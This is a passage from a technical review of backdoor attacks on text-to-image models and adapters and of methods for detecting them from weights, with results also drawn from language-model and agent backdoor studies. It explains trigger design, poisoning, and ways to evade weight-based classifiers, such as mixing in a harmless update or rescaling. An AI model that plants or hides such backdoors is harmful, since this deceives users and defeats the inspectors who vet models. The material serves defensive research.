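In a second experiment, the adapters were for artistic styles such as pixel art, and adding "high-quality" to the prompt produced nudity, gore or other offensive content. The attack's success rate was between 75 and 88 per cent. People often add such words to get a better picture, which makes this trigger more troubling than a Cyrillic letter.

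The backdoor can still work when users combine several adapters, as they often do. When Lyu and colleagues loaded four of their backdoored car adapters together, the success rate fell only to 91.6 per cent. With four style adapters, it fell from 81.4 to 65.5 per cent, and ordinary pictures also followed their prompts less well.

Lyu and colleagues also trained an ordinary adapter on the poisoned data, without their additions, and its trigger worked only 5.4 per cent of the time. They attribute this to "semantic conflict". The text encoder gives "car" and "cool car" similar vectors, but the training data pair the first with a car and the second with a cat. A low-rank update tends to change the response to similar vectors in similar ways, so the clean and poisoned examples push the weights in opposite directions, and the clean examples outnumber the poisoned ones at a poison rate of 30 per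 cent.

MasqLoRA avoids the conflict by changing the text encoder's output. An additional loss pulls the trigger's vector towards the target's and away from the vector for "car". The denoising network then receives two clearly different inputs, and it can already draw a cat. When Lyu and colleagues set the weight of this loss to zero, the success rate was low again, which supports their explanation. When they set it too high, "car" alone began to produce cats.

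The explanation applies only to triggers that resemble ordinary phrases. In the VillanDiffusion experiments, the invented word "mignneko" worked with a small, plainly trained adapter. Adapter size may also have contributed to the failure with "cool car", since the plainly trained adapter that failed had 15 million parameters and MasqLoRA's had 28 million.

### Comparing the attacks

The EvilEdit and MasqLoRA papers both ran earlier attacks beside their own. Parameters here means all the numbers that a method is free to change:

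| Attack | Part changed | Parameters | Success, Wang and colleagues | Success, Lyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling the Artist | text encoder | 123 million | 98.4% | not tested |
| BadT2I | denoising network | 860 million | 47.5% | 75.2% |
| Personalisation | denoising network | 860 million | 69.8% | 82.5% |
| EvilEdit | key and value matrices | 19 million | 100% | 98.3% |
| Plainly poisoned adapter | adapter | 15 million | not tested | 5.4% |
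| MasqLoRA | adapter | 28 million | not tested | 99.8% |

The parameter counts show that both teams tested the weaker version of personalisation, which trains the denoising network. A comparison with Textual Inversion would have been closer.

BadT2I's success rate differs by almost 28 points between the two comparisons, and the paper that introduced it reports 65.8 per cent for dogs and cats. The teams used different triggers, targets and judges, so a gap of one or two points between the best attacks means little. In both comparisons, changing more parameters does not make an attack more successful. BadT2I can change 45 times as many parameters as EvilEdit but succeeds less often.

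The papers' measures of side effects are even harder to compare. MasqLoRA has an FID of 15.97 in its own paper, slightly better than EvilEdit's 16.31. But Lyu and colleagues compared their adapter's images with a clean adapter's, and the other attacks' images with the base model's, so the two figures do not show which attack does less damage.

### Where to look in the file

A downloaded text-to-image model contains a dictionary, a text encoder, a denoising network and an autoencoder. A defender who has the base model can compare each part with the original. Any part that is identical has had no backdoor planted in it, so the defender can concentrate on the rest. Rickrolling the Artist changes the text encoder and leaves the denoising network unchanged, while BadT2I does the reverse. A defender who inspects only the denoising network will therefore miss both Rickrolling the Artist and the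 Textual Inversion attack.

The defender should check the dictionary for added entries and for existing entries whose vectors have changed. In an adapter, the defender should check both the text-encoder part and the denoising part. A text-encoder part is not suspicious in itself, since Lyu and colleagues describe training both parts as common practice. Models with several text encoders, such as Stable Diffusion 3 with its three, take more work to check. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) examines which of a model's encoders an attacker must alter for different targets and whether a small update to those is enough.

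The number of altered parameters does not reliably show how visible a change is. EvilEdit alters few parameters, but in a very regular way. Stable Diffusion v1.5 has 32 key and value matrices in its cross-attention layers. The largest have 1,280 rows and 768 columns, or about 983,000 entries, but 2,048 numbers are enough to describe a rank-one change to such a matrix. The row vector in the formula depends only on the words used in the edit, so it is the same in all 32 matrices. Ordinary training on thousands of varied pictures is unlikely to leave such a pattern, and methods that analyze the weight difference can look for changes concentrated in a single direction. BadT2I can spread its change over 860 million parameters, so each matrix may change only a little and in many directions.

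Such a pattern shows that somebody edited the meaning of a phrase, but not why. Wang and colleagues adapted their method from tools for correcting a model's assumptions or changing its information about a concept. Struppek and colleagues likewise used their own attack to make an encoder ignore words associated with nudity. A defender who finds such an edit still has to find out which phrase it affects and what the model now draws in response.

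MasqLoRA has a different weakness. It works only by separating "cool car" from "car", and a defender can measure that separation. Lyu and colleagues found that the similarity between the two phrases fell sharply in the backdoored adapter, whereas a clean adapter stayed close to the base model. Comparing related phrases before using an adapter can therefore reveal the backdoor, but only if the trigger is among the phrases tested. This is feasible for common adjectives but much harder for whole sentences. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a move in recent attacks from rare tokens to triggers built into the natural wording of a sentence, and nobody can list all of those in advance.

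## What a backdoor changes in the weights and how it shows

Nobody can test every possible trigger phrase, but a backdoored model's weights contain the backdoor whether or not anyone uses it. If a published model draws a cat for "beautiful cat" and an altered copy draws a zebra from the same prompt, starting noise and software, the difference must come from the weights. The altered weights must encode a condition, that the trigger is present, and a response strong enough to override the cat. In the EvilEdit formula, the row encodes the condition and the column encodes the response.

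Like a backdoor, a harmless adapter that teaches a model to draw someone's dog has to encode a condition and a response. An inspector can therefore identify a backdoor from a change in the weights only if that change looks different from what ordinary training produces.

### The size and direction of a weight difference

An inspector calculates the weight difference ΔW by subtracting the base model's weights from the suspect model's, one matrix at a time. An adapter file already contains ΔW as the product BA. For an input x, the change adds ΔW x to the layer's output.

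*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in July 2026, uses a simple model of an adapter that teaches one subject:

ΔW = γ w aᵀ, so that ΔW x = γ (a·x) w

Here a is the input direction that activates the change, w is the direction the change adds to the output, and γ is its strength. With γ = 2, w = (0.6, 0.8) and a = (1, 0), the matrix ΔW has the rows (1.2, 0) and (1.6, 0). ΔW adds (1.2, 1.6) to the output for the input (1, 0) and nothing for the input (0, 1), which is perpendicular to a.

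Three statistics describe such a matrix:

- **The norm** is its total size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the example it is √(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2.
- **The singular values** show how this size divides among directions. Any matrix is a sum of simple products, ΔW = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …, in which the output directions u have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, as are the input directions v. The singular values σ run from largest to smallest, and their squares add up to the square of the norm. In the example σ_1 is 2 and the other is zero.
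- **The leading singular direction** is u_1, the output direction in which the change acts most strongly. In the example it is w itself, (0.6, 0.8). Its sign is arbitrary, because reversing both u_1 and v_1 gives the same product.

Dividing the whole matrix by four gives the rows (0.3, 0) and (0.4, 0). The norm falls from 2 to 0.5, but the leading singular direction is still (0.6, 0.8). Changing the trigger doesn't alter this direction either. With a = (0, 1), the same numbers move to the second column, so the weight change responds to a different input but adds the same vector to the output.

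The norm does not show whether one direction dominates. A matrix with eight equal singular values of about 0.71 also has a norm of 2. The stable rank, ‖ΔW‖²/σ_1², distinguishes the two matrices. It is 1 for the matrix in the example and 8 for this one.

Singular values also put a lower limit on a backdoor's trace, because the change in a layer's output can't be longer than σ_1 times the length of the input. If overriding the cat takes a change of length 5 and the input has length 10, then σ_1 must be at least 0.5. This limit applies only when the attacker alters a single layer. An attacker can also train the whole network and spread the response over many layers, so each may need only a small change.

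### Comparison with the base model

Suppose ordinary fine-tuning shifts each of 1,000 weight vectors by 0.01, while a targeted edit shifts just one of them by 0.32. Both changes have a total norm of about 0.32, so calculating one norm for the whole matrix would not distinguish them. Comparing the vectors one by one would reveal the edit, because its largest shift is 32 times greater than the largest from fine-tuning.

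Microsoft's guidance of November 2026 concerns language models, especially those that act as agents and run commands on a user's computer. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in three such models by editing fewer than ten neurons, which are units of a layer with their own weight vectors. In one model they edited seven of more than 12,000 neurons, and the backdoor worked in at least 98.8 per cent of triggered tests. They advise sites that host models to compare each one with its declared base, because fine-tuning and quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision, change the weights broadly, whereas backdooring a neuron changes a few vectors by a lot.

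Microsoft also recommends repeating the comparison after every update, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. A dishonest employee or an intruder with a stolen account could alter a model that was clean when the company first checked it.

For image models, the contrast should reveal EvilEdit but may miss attacks that train the whole denoising network, such as BadDiffusion and BadT2I. A broad change is therefore only weak evidence that the model is clean.

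The inspector also needs the right base model. If a publisher names Stable Diffusion v1.5 but started from someone else's fine-tuned version of it, ΔW also includes the changes from that fine-tuning, which may be large enough to hide a small edit.

Without a base model for comparison, the inspector has to judge from the weights alone which ones look unusual. Zeng and colleagues used AI agents to build a detector for this task. It caught 91.4 per cent of the edited test models, with a false-positive rate of 9.7 per cent. But Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a co-author, says in an interview quoted by Help Net Security that reliable detection requires the original weights and that no scan can prove a model safe.

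In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at Exabeam, objects that Microsoft's announcement gives no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. The research paper gives both rates for its own test models. But Kirkwood also points out that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner would catch an attacker who designs around it, and the paper's figures don't show that either.

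### Disturbing the weights to expose the target

Adversarial neuron pruning is an older method for image classifiers that requires neither the base model nor the trigger. It is based on the expectation that a suitable small disturbance of the weights would make a backdoored classifier assign the attacker's label to every image. In the simple model above, the disturbance would produce the response w without the condition a.

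Chou and colleagues tried this on BadDiffusion in their first paper, hoping that disturbing the model would reveal its target image. The original method scales each disturbance to the size of the weight, which made the training gradients explode, so they used absolute sizes and a different optimiser. They then varied the learning rate of the search, the largest disturbance allowed and the poison rate of the model.

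The best result was an MSE of 0.013 between the recovered image and the true target, reached after the third pass through the data at a poison rate of 50 per cent. After the fourth pass, with the same learning rate and poison rate, the error jumped to 0.106. At a poison rate of 5 per cent, the error rose from 0.114 to 0.163 over five passes with a learning rate of 0.0002. With a learning rate of 0.0001, it first fell from 0.062 to 0.030 but rose to 0.106 by the end of the search, and the recovered image could turn plain black. Larger disturbances usually helped, but not reliably.

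A defender would probably get worse results than these, because Chou and colleagues chose the best pass by comparing each result with the true target, which a defender does not have. They also tested only backdoored models, so they did not measure false alarms. They judged the method unstable and called for more research on detection.

### What an adapter's weights show about its training

An adapter is easier to study than a whole model because its file contains only the changes to the base model's weights. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* tests whether those changes reveal what the adapter was trained to draw. The aim is to find adapters for child sexual abuse imagery without generating any pictures, since doing so may be illegal. The researchers did not train any such adapters. They used harmless proxies, mainly the apparent age of people in synthetic portraits.

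For Stable Diffusion v1.5, they read the 16 value matrices of the cross-attention layers. These matrices produce the vectors that each layer mixes into the image in progress, so their output directions correspond to what an adapter adds to the picture. The method works as follows:

1. Calculate ΔW = BA for each matrix and find its leading singular direction.
2. Choose the signs consistently, since u_1 and −u_1 are the same direction.
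3. Join the 16 directions into one list of 12,480 numbers.
4. Train a simple classifier on the lists from adapters whose subject is known.

An ordinary processor can do all of this, without prompts or images.

The main benchmark has 957 adapters, each trained on a single subject. There are 300 for faces of different ages, 300 for genera of plants and animals, 100 each for birds, scenes and objects, 47 for textures and 10 for types of land cover. The researchers varied the rank, the learning rate, the optimiser and the captions at random, so that the classifier could not rely on a fixed training recipe. They scored it by calculating an AUROC for each category against the other six and averaging the seven results. They then repeated the test with other statistics of ΔW:

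| What the classifier receives | Numbers per adapter | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First three output directions of each matrix | 37,440 | 0.985 |
| Leading singular direction | 12,480 | 0.979 |
| Eight largest singular values | 128 | 0.959 |
| Average of each row of ΔW | 12,480 | 0.872 |
| Norm | 16 | 0.850 |

The direction identifies the subject much better than the norm does. The norm supplies only 16 numbers, which could explain part of the gap, but the row averages contain as many numbers as the directions and do little better than the norm. The singular values do surprisingly well, so how the change is divided among directions also depends on the subject.

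Despite an average AUROC of 0.98, the classifier was right only about 76 per cent of the time, averaged over the categories, when it had to name one category for each adapter. It often confused birds, scenes, textures and genera, which all come from detailed photographs of the natural world.

The leading input direction, v_1, was much less informative, with an AUROC of 0.822. The way LoRA training begins may explain this. At the start B is zero and A is random. If the training signal has the form w aᵀ, the first update gives

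ΔW = −η w (AᵀA a)ᵀ

where η is the learning rate. The output direction is exactly w, but the input direction is a after multiplication by a random matrix. If this also holds for backdoored adapters, their weights should reveal the target more clearly than the trigger.

Because each category came from its own collection of pictures, the classifier might have learned to recognise the collection rather than the subject. The researchers checked this with birds, which appear in two collections. A classifier trained on birds from one collection and tested on birds from the other reached an AUROC of 0.77 or 0.85, depending on which collection it was trained on, compared with 0.957 when trained on both. So the direction carries information about the subject, but part of the score depends on the collection. The age test avoids this problem because all the faces come from one collection, and its AUROC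 was 0.993. The method also worked on SDXL and on FLUX.1-schnell, a newer model without a U-Net, but each base model needs its own classifier.

### Noise, rescaling and mixing

Someone who wants to evade a classifier could tamper with an adapter's weights before publishing it. The institute's researchers tried several simple ways of doing this on the age adapters, without retraining the classifier. Dividing or multiplying the weights by four left the AUROC at 0.992, as expected from the arithmetic. Storing the weights with 4 bits each reduced it to 0.990. Random noise as large as the weights themselves reduced it to 0.985, and noise twice as large reduced it to 0.971.

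Noise does so little because it has no preferred direction. If one adds noise directly to a 1,280 × 768 matrix until the noise has the same norm as the update, its largest singular value is only about 6 per cent of that norm. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* gives a limit on how far such a disturbance can turn the leading direction:

sin(angle) ≤ ε / (g − ε)

Here ε is the largest singular value of the disturbance and g is the gap between the update's two largest singular values, with ε smaller than g. If the update has a single direction, the noise in this example turns that direction by less than 4 degrees.

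A deliberate attacker can do better by mixing in a strong harmless update. If the hidden update has a singular value of 2 and a harmless one at right angles to it has a singular value of 3, the harmless direction is the strongest in an equal mixture. The hidden direction is second, and an inspector who reads several directions could still find it. This can also happen without any attempt at evasion. MasqLoRA's adapter does draw attractive cars, and that ordinary function may account for its strongest direction. The institute's researchers also found two other moderately effective evasion methods, but withheld the details.

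### A subject hidden behind a trigger

One experiment in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* deals directly with backdoors. The researchers trained 60 adapters to learn a person's apparent age only with the trigger "sks person", using harmless images as regularisation. Another 60 adapters learned age without a trigger.

For the open adapters, the classifier distinguished adults, youths and children perfectly, with an average AUROC of 1.00. For the adapters with a trigger, the average was 0.83. The paper compares this with a chance level of 0.33, which applies to accuracy with three equally common classes. Chance for AUROC is 0.5 regardless of the number of classes. The hidden age was still recoverable, but the margin over chance was 0.33, which is smaller than the paper's comparison implies.

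The AUROC also varied with age. It was 0.96 for children, the group that matters most for this purpose, but 0.68 for youths. If the three groups were the same size, each had only 20 adapters, and the margin of error around 0.68 is about 0.15 either way, so the low end is close to chance. The classifier apparently learned from other adapters with the same trigger and known ages, which a real inspector would seldom have.

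The classifier also separated the 60 adapters with a trigger from the 60 open ones perfectly (AUROC 1.00). However, it may have recognised the effect of the additional harmless images rather than the backdoor, because only the backdoored adapters had those images in their training data.

Another experiment in the same study makes this explanation plausible. The researchers mixed portraits into the training data of adapters for other subjects and compared them with adapters trained without portraits. When portraits made up 5 to 10 per cent of the data, the leading directions separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88, and at 50 per cent the separation was perfect. The method is therefore sensitive to what else is in the training set. Testing for the trigger itself would require a third group with the same harmless images but no hidden subject. Honest publishers use regularisation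 too, so a detector that reacts to it would flag their adapters.

The experiment shows that hiding a subject behind a trigger doesn't remove it from the weights. However, the classifier tested for one known attribute. It is harder to determine whether an adapter hides anything at all. When the researchers searched for unusual adapters without specifying an attribute, the search detected textures well (AUROC 0.96) but did no better than chance on age (0.49).

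### Running the model on random inputs

An inspector can also measure what the altered weights do inside the running model. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, call their version Gaussian probing. They load the adapter into its base model, draw many arrays of random noise and run the denoising process on each. At every step, they record the activations, the intermediate values that a chosen layer produces. The average over m noise arrays and T steps describes the adapter:

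Φ = (1/m) Σ_j (1/T) Σ_t H_t(ν_j)

Here H_t(ν_j) is the list of activations at step t for noise array ν_j. A classifier then learns to distinguish the averages of harmful adapters from those of harmless ones. The program never decodes a finished image, so nobody has to look at one. With 1,024 noise arrays and 30 steps, this method requires 30,720 runs of the denoising network per adapter, whereas computing the leading singular direction requires none.

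Suriyakumar and colleagues developed the method for adapters openly specialised in sexual or abusive images. It is less suited to backdoors because its inputs, random noise and an empty prompt, do not contain the trigger. In the simple model, if a·x is zero, ΔW x is zero however large γ is. A well-made backdoor would therefore have little effect on the activations. Imperfect backdoors, and any ordinary training done alongside them, may still affect the activations, but these tests did not measure how much.

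Experiments on real adapters confirm that size is a poor basis for detection. Suriyakumar and colleagues collected about a thousand SDXL adapters from Civitai, roughly half of them for adult content. The adult adapters had a median rank of 64, compared with 32 for the others, and twice the median learning rate. A classifier given only the norm of each layer did about as well as one given a compressed version of all the weights. It had apparently learned to recognise the training habits of people who make adult adapters.

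An uploader can change such habits easily. When Suriyakumar and colleagues rescaled every layer's ΔW to a norm of 1, the AUROC of the classifier based on the compressed weights fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while that of Gaussian probing rose from 0.924 to 0.943. The rescaling must change the adapter's behaviour somewhat, although they describe it as leaving the behaviour unchanged. A layer's contribution is proportional to its ΔW, and each layer had its own scaling factor, so a user could not undo the change with a single strength setting. The test shows that Gaussian probing still works after rescaling, but not that an attacker could rescale every layer this way without affecting the pictures.

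Authorised organisations also gave the team access to adapters made to generate child abuse imagery: 18 for Stable Diffusion v1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX.1-dev. Gaussian probing identified all of them. It wrongly flagged less than 1 per cent of harmless adapters for the first two models and about 4 per cent for FLUX.1-dev. The samples are small, so even finding all 18 Stable Diffusion v1.5 adapters is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 15 per cent.

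The UK AI Security Institute tested both methods on its own adapters. Across the seven categories, Gaussian probing had an average AUROC of 0.986 and the leading singular direction had 0.976. The singular direction was better at recognising age (0.993 compared with 0.967) and genera (0.987 compared with 0.860). Combining the two methods raised the average to between 0.993 and 0.995, so each detects some things that the other misses. The comparison may understate how well probing works, because the institute recorded activations from only one layer, whereas Suriyakumar and colleagues got their best results by combining several.

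Both methods can miss changes to the text encoder. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that probing the U-Net alone entirely missed adapters that altered only the encoder. Probing the encoder as well raised the detection rate for adult adapters by 28 percentage points for Stable Diffusion v1.5. The institute did not test its method on text encoders, so its results do not cover backdoors like those in Rickrolling the Artist.

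## How reliable detection from weights is

Most controlled experiments on finding backdoors in weights use language models. Researchers have trained thousands of backdoored adapters for these models, whereas the UK AI Security Institute's image study had 60 adapters with a hidden subject. An inspector can calculate the norm and singular values of a weight difference in the same way for language and image models. Detection thresholds transfer much less well, and some fail even when applied to a different language model.

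Signs that a weight change serves a single narrow purpose are probably weaker evidence of a backdoor in image adapters than in language adapters. In the language experiments, most clean adapters learn a broad task, such as answering questions or writing code, and a backdoor adds a narrow rule. Many harmless image adapters are also narrow, because they tie one word to one subject.

### High scores on familiar attacks

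In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) report perfect detection of backdoored adapters for three language models with two to three billion parameters (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B). For each model, they calibrated a separate detector on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. The triggers were the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", with poison rates of 1, 3 and 5 per cent.

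The detector reads the changes to four attention matrices in one layer: the query, key and value matrices and the output matrix that follows them. For each matrix it calculates five numbers:

- the largest singular value
- the norm
- the largest singular value's share of the sum of all of them
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few dominate
- the kurtosis of the matrix entries, which is high when a few entries are unusually large

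For example, if the singular values are 6, 1 and 1, the largest has a share of 0.75 and the entropy is 0.74. Three equal values would give a share of 0.33 and an entropy of 1.10. A logistic regression adds up the 20 numbers with learned weights to produce the final score.

This detector classified all 100 test adapters correctly for each of the three models. An earlier version of the work, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, used 500 adapters for a single model, Llama-3.2-3B, and reported 97 per cent accuracy with less than 2 per cent false positives.

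The detector got its perfect score on a test set that closely resembled the calibration set. Both sets contained the same two triggers at the same poison rates, and the clean test adapters came from four of the eight datasets used for calibration. The adapters apparently changed only the layer that the detector reads, so it didn't have to find the altered layer. Even with no false alarms among 50 clean adapters, the true chance of a false alarm on any one clean model could be as high as 6 per cent.

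The output matrix sometimes showed what the backdoor would make the model write. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues converted the leading singular direction of Llama's output matrix into a ranked list of 20 tokens and looked for forms of "HACK", part of the attacker's target. At a poison rate of 5 per cent, the first such token ranked 4.75 on average. At 1 per cent the average was 20.35, where 21 means the list contained no such token. This method therefore seldom revealed the target of a lightly poisoned adapter, although the full detector still caught such adapters.

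In a smaller experiment, reported in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026), a single number was enough to detect backdoored adapters from their weights. The adapters specialised the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 to recognise prompts that try to manipulate a language model. The trigger, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", made a backdoored adapter classify such prompts as harmless. Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 ordinary ones made the trigger work every time, while accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 95 per cent.

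For each adapter, Lelle calculated the norm of the change in each of 196 matrices, adjusted it for the matrix's size and took the standard deviation of the results. All 30 backdoored adapters had higher values than any of the four clean ones. This separation is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the lowest backdoored value was only 1 per cent above the highest clean one. Four clean adapters are also far too few to show how often the test would wrongly flag an honest publisher's adapter.

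The two studies disagree about which statistic reveals a backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the norm alone was nearly useless, with an average AUROC between 0.57 and 0.61, while measures of concentration did much better. Lelle found the reverse. Norms separated the adapters, and concentration measures scored between 0.52 and 0.64. One possible reason is that the weights grew most in the feed-forward blocks of Lelle's adapters, while the other detector uses only attention matrices. The best single statistic also differed for each of the three models in the first study. An inspector who has to choose a statistic without backdoored examples from the same kind of model may well choose the wrong one.

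### Attacks the detector has not seen

In practice, an inspector doesn't know which attack to expect. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by training a detector on one attack and trying it on others. It used PADBench, a public collection of 13,300 adapters for language models.

Sun and colleagues built this collection in 2025 for their own detector, PEFTGuard, which feeds the complete changes to the query and value matrices into a neural network. This preserves all the information, but for a model with seven billion parameters, one adapter takes up about 4 gibibytes and a training set of 850 adapters takes up 3.3 tebibytes. Z-PEFT instead divides each matrix among the layer's attention heads, which work in parallel, and describes each head's part by 16 numbers calculated from its singular values. This reduces the same 850 adapters to 164 mebibytes.

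The main experiment used four attacks on Llama-2-7B adapters that sort news articles by topic. Their triggers were an inserted sentence, rare words, a particular sentence structure and a particular writing style. Z-PEFT had these AUROC values:

| Trained on | Tested on sentence | Tested on rare words | Tested on structure | Tested on style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 0.999 | 0.829 | 0.917 | 0.882 |
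| Rare words | 0.903 | 0.998 | 0.776 | 0.894 |
| Sentence structure | 0.880 | 0.601 | 1.000 | 0.959 |
| Writing style | 0.952 | 0.872 | 0.996 | 1.000 |

Z-PEFT was almost perfect when the attack was the same in training and testing. On unseen attacks it averaged 0.872, with a range from 0.601 to 0.996. PEFTGuard was just as good on familiar attacks and averaged 0.815 on unseen ones. What a detector learns seems to depend partly on how the attacker built the trigger. For instance, Z-PEFT detected sentence-structure triggers well after training on writing-style triggers, but training on sentence-structure triggers hardly helped it detect rare-word triggers.

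The earlier detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues averaged 0.479 on unseen attacks, slightly worse than guessing. Even when trained on the same attack it was tested on, it scored only 0.45, 0.41 and 0.64 on three of the four attacks, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. Pitzalis and colleagues used a version that reduces one layer to five numbers and does not keep the attention matrices separate. The newer version, which uses 20 numbers, might do better, but PADBench contains only two of the four matrices it needs.

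Training on several attacks helps Z-PEFT detect unseen ones. When it was trained on three of the four attacks and tested on the fourth, it scored between 0.910 and 0.989. But in a broader test with several datasets and adapter types, it scored only 0.635 on one unseen attack, even though its training data included another attack that used the same dataset.

The worst failure came from a change in the adapters' training method. AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA that sets each matrix's rank during training. When Pitzalis and colleagues left AdaLoRA adapters out of Z-PEFT's training set, the detector scored 0.263 on them, which means it usually rated clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones. This problem did not occur with three other variants that were absent from its training set.

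The known attacks on text-to-image models, such as EvilEdit, BadT2I and MasqLoRA, differ from one another at least as much as these four do. A detector that recognises one of them may miss another, and the results on language models give no reason to expect otherwise.

### Larger models

Lelle repeated the norm experiment on a larger Qwen model, with seven billion parameters, and on a small Llama model. The table gives the AUROC of two statistics, the standard deviation of the norms and their mean:

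| Base model | Clean adapters | Backdoored adapters | Standard deviation | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 4 | 30 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 4 | 19 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 3 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

None of the 19 statistics tested on the larger Qwen model reached 0.70. At a threshold that flagged no clean adapters, the best statistic detected nine of the 19 backdoored adapters.

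The backdoor had a smaller effect in the larger model, where clean adapters also varied more. Poisoning shifted the statistic by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters in the small Qwen model, but by only a quarter of the standard deviation in the large one. Clean adapters vary partly because each training run begins with a random seed, which determines the adapter's initial weights and the order of the examples. A defender who could train a clean adapter from the attacker's seed and data might be able to subtract this variation, but the downloaded file contains neither.

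The larger model was easier to attack. On average, it needed 15 poisoned examples for the trigger to work at least 90 per cent of the time, compared with 23 for the smaller one.

The perfect score on the Llama model is weak evidence. With three adapters of each kind, any one statistic has a 1 in 10 chance of separating them completely by luck, in either direction, and Lelle tried many. The statistic that worked on the small Qwen model was close to chance on the Llama model, which is about the same size, so size is not the only factor. The inspector therefore has to choose and calibrate the statistic again for each base model.

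Despite the drop to 0.65, backdoors in large models can still be detected. Z-PEFT was nearly perfect on Llama-2 models with seven and 13 billion parameters when it was tested on types of attack it had seen in training. Simple statistics fail on larger models because the trace is too faint for any single norm, but Z-PEFT uses roughly 50,000 numbers per adapter and can pick up fainter patterns. However, it needs hundreds of labelled adapters to learn a pattern, and the next attack may leave a different one.

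TrojAI, a long-running programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2019 to find hidden backdoors in finished models, reached a similar conclusion. Outside teams submitted detectors for testing on models the teams had not seen. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), concludes that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when the inspector has a set of reference models. On large, complex architectures its effectiveness "degrades significantly" because the trace becomes statistically insignificant. Trigger inversion takes far more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew.

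Reese and colleagues also found that a detector for one kind of model, such as an image classifier, often failed on another, such as a language model, and that adapting it took considerable work. The programme covered image classifiers, object detectors, language models and game-playing agents, but no image generators, so these scores may not carry over to diffusion models.

Another difficulty is that models can acquire something like a backdoor without an attacker. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" trojans and give the example of a classifier that associates cows with grass because they appeared together in its training pictures. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger. A detector may therefore find a real weakness in a model that nobody tampered with, so an alarm is not evidence of the publisher's intentions.

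The denoising networks of Stable Diffusion v1.5 and SDXL are closer in parameter count to Lelle's small models than to the large one. But parameter count is a poor guide to how visible a backdoor would be, because two small language models behaved very differently. The only reliable way to find out is to plant backdoors in copies of the image model itself and measure how visible they are.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

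The detectors so far return a score. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that also identifies part of the trigger, without running the suspect model. The method requires the base model and about five clean models fine-tuned from it.

If fine-tuning taught a model to respond to a particular token, the changes to its early layers should affect that token unusually strongly. Khilar therefore runs each token through the base model, records the vector x that reaches a given layer, and multiplies it by the weight difference ΔW. The length ‖ΔW x‖ measures how much fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token.

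These lengths are misleading on their own, because every fine-tuned version of a base model tends to amplify the same tokens. Even between two unrelated clean models, the lengths had a correlation of 0.78. So the method compares each token with its own normal value:

z = (‖ΔW x‖ − μ) / s

Here μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the same length in comparisons between clean models. Suppose one token has a length of 8.0, with μ = 7.8 and s = 0.4, and another has a length of 3.0, with μ = 2.0 and s = 0.2. The first has a z of 0.5 and the second a z of 5, so the second is the suspicious one despite its smaller length. The program averages the lengths over related matrices, takes each token's highest z across several early layers and returns the token with the largest value.

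Khilar tested the method on backdoored versions of two small language models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. The backdoor made them agree with a user's wrong answer to a question about capital cities. In all 14 ordinary cases, the token the method ranked first out of roughly 50,000 was part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", for example, it could return "ledger". The 14 models had only six trigger phrases, but Khilar had settled on the main statistic before inventing any of them.

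Khilar's models were fully fine-tuned, so no random LoRA matrix obscured the input directions, and comparing the models with clean ones removed much of the remaining noise. These differences may explain the apparent conflict with the image study, where input directions revealed less than output directions.

The method can find traces of a backdoor in weights that the backdoor does not need. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the trigger still succeeded 97 per cent of the time. The backdoor apparently depends on many layers, since no group of four was necessary for it to work, but the first eight together were. The method also ranked the trigger first in one model where further training had already destroyed the backdoor.

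Lelle found a similar mismatch by replacing the output of selected matrices with the output of a clean adapter. The test covered two of the three kinds of feed-forward matrix, the one whose weights had grown most and the one whose weights had grown least. Replacing the output of the kind that had grown least in four layers reduced the attack success rate from 73 to 3 per cent, while doing the same for the kind that had grown most reduced it to 10 per cent.

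A defender therefore can't repair a model just by undoing its most suspicious weight changes. Knowing the trigger is more useful. In Khilar's tests on six trigger phrases, deleting the recovered token from every prompt reduced the backdoor's average success rate from 100 to 5 per cent. Editing the weights to ignore the token reduced it to 10 per cent.

The idea might carry over to image models, because their text encoders and cross-attention layers also multiply text vectors by weight matrices. But a scan of single words could miss EvilEdit's trigger "beautiful cat", since that attack preserves the response to each word on its own. The inspector would have to test phrases, which are far more numerous than words. Khilar's models kept their original dictionary vectors, so the experiments don't cover an attack like Textual Inversion, which puts the backdoor in the dictionary.

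### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

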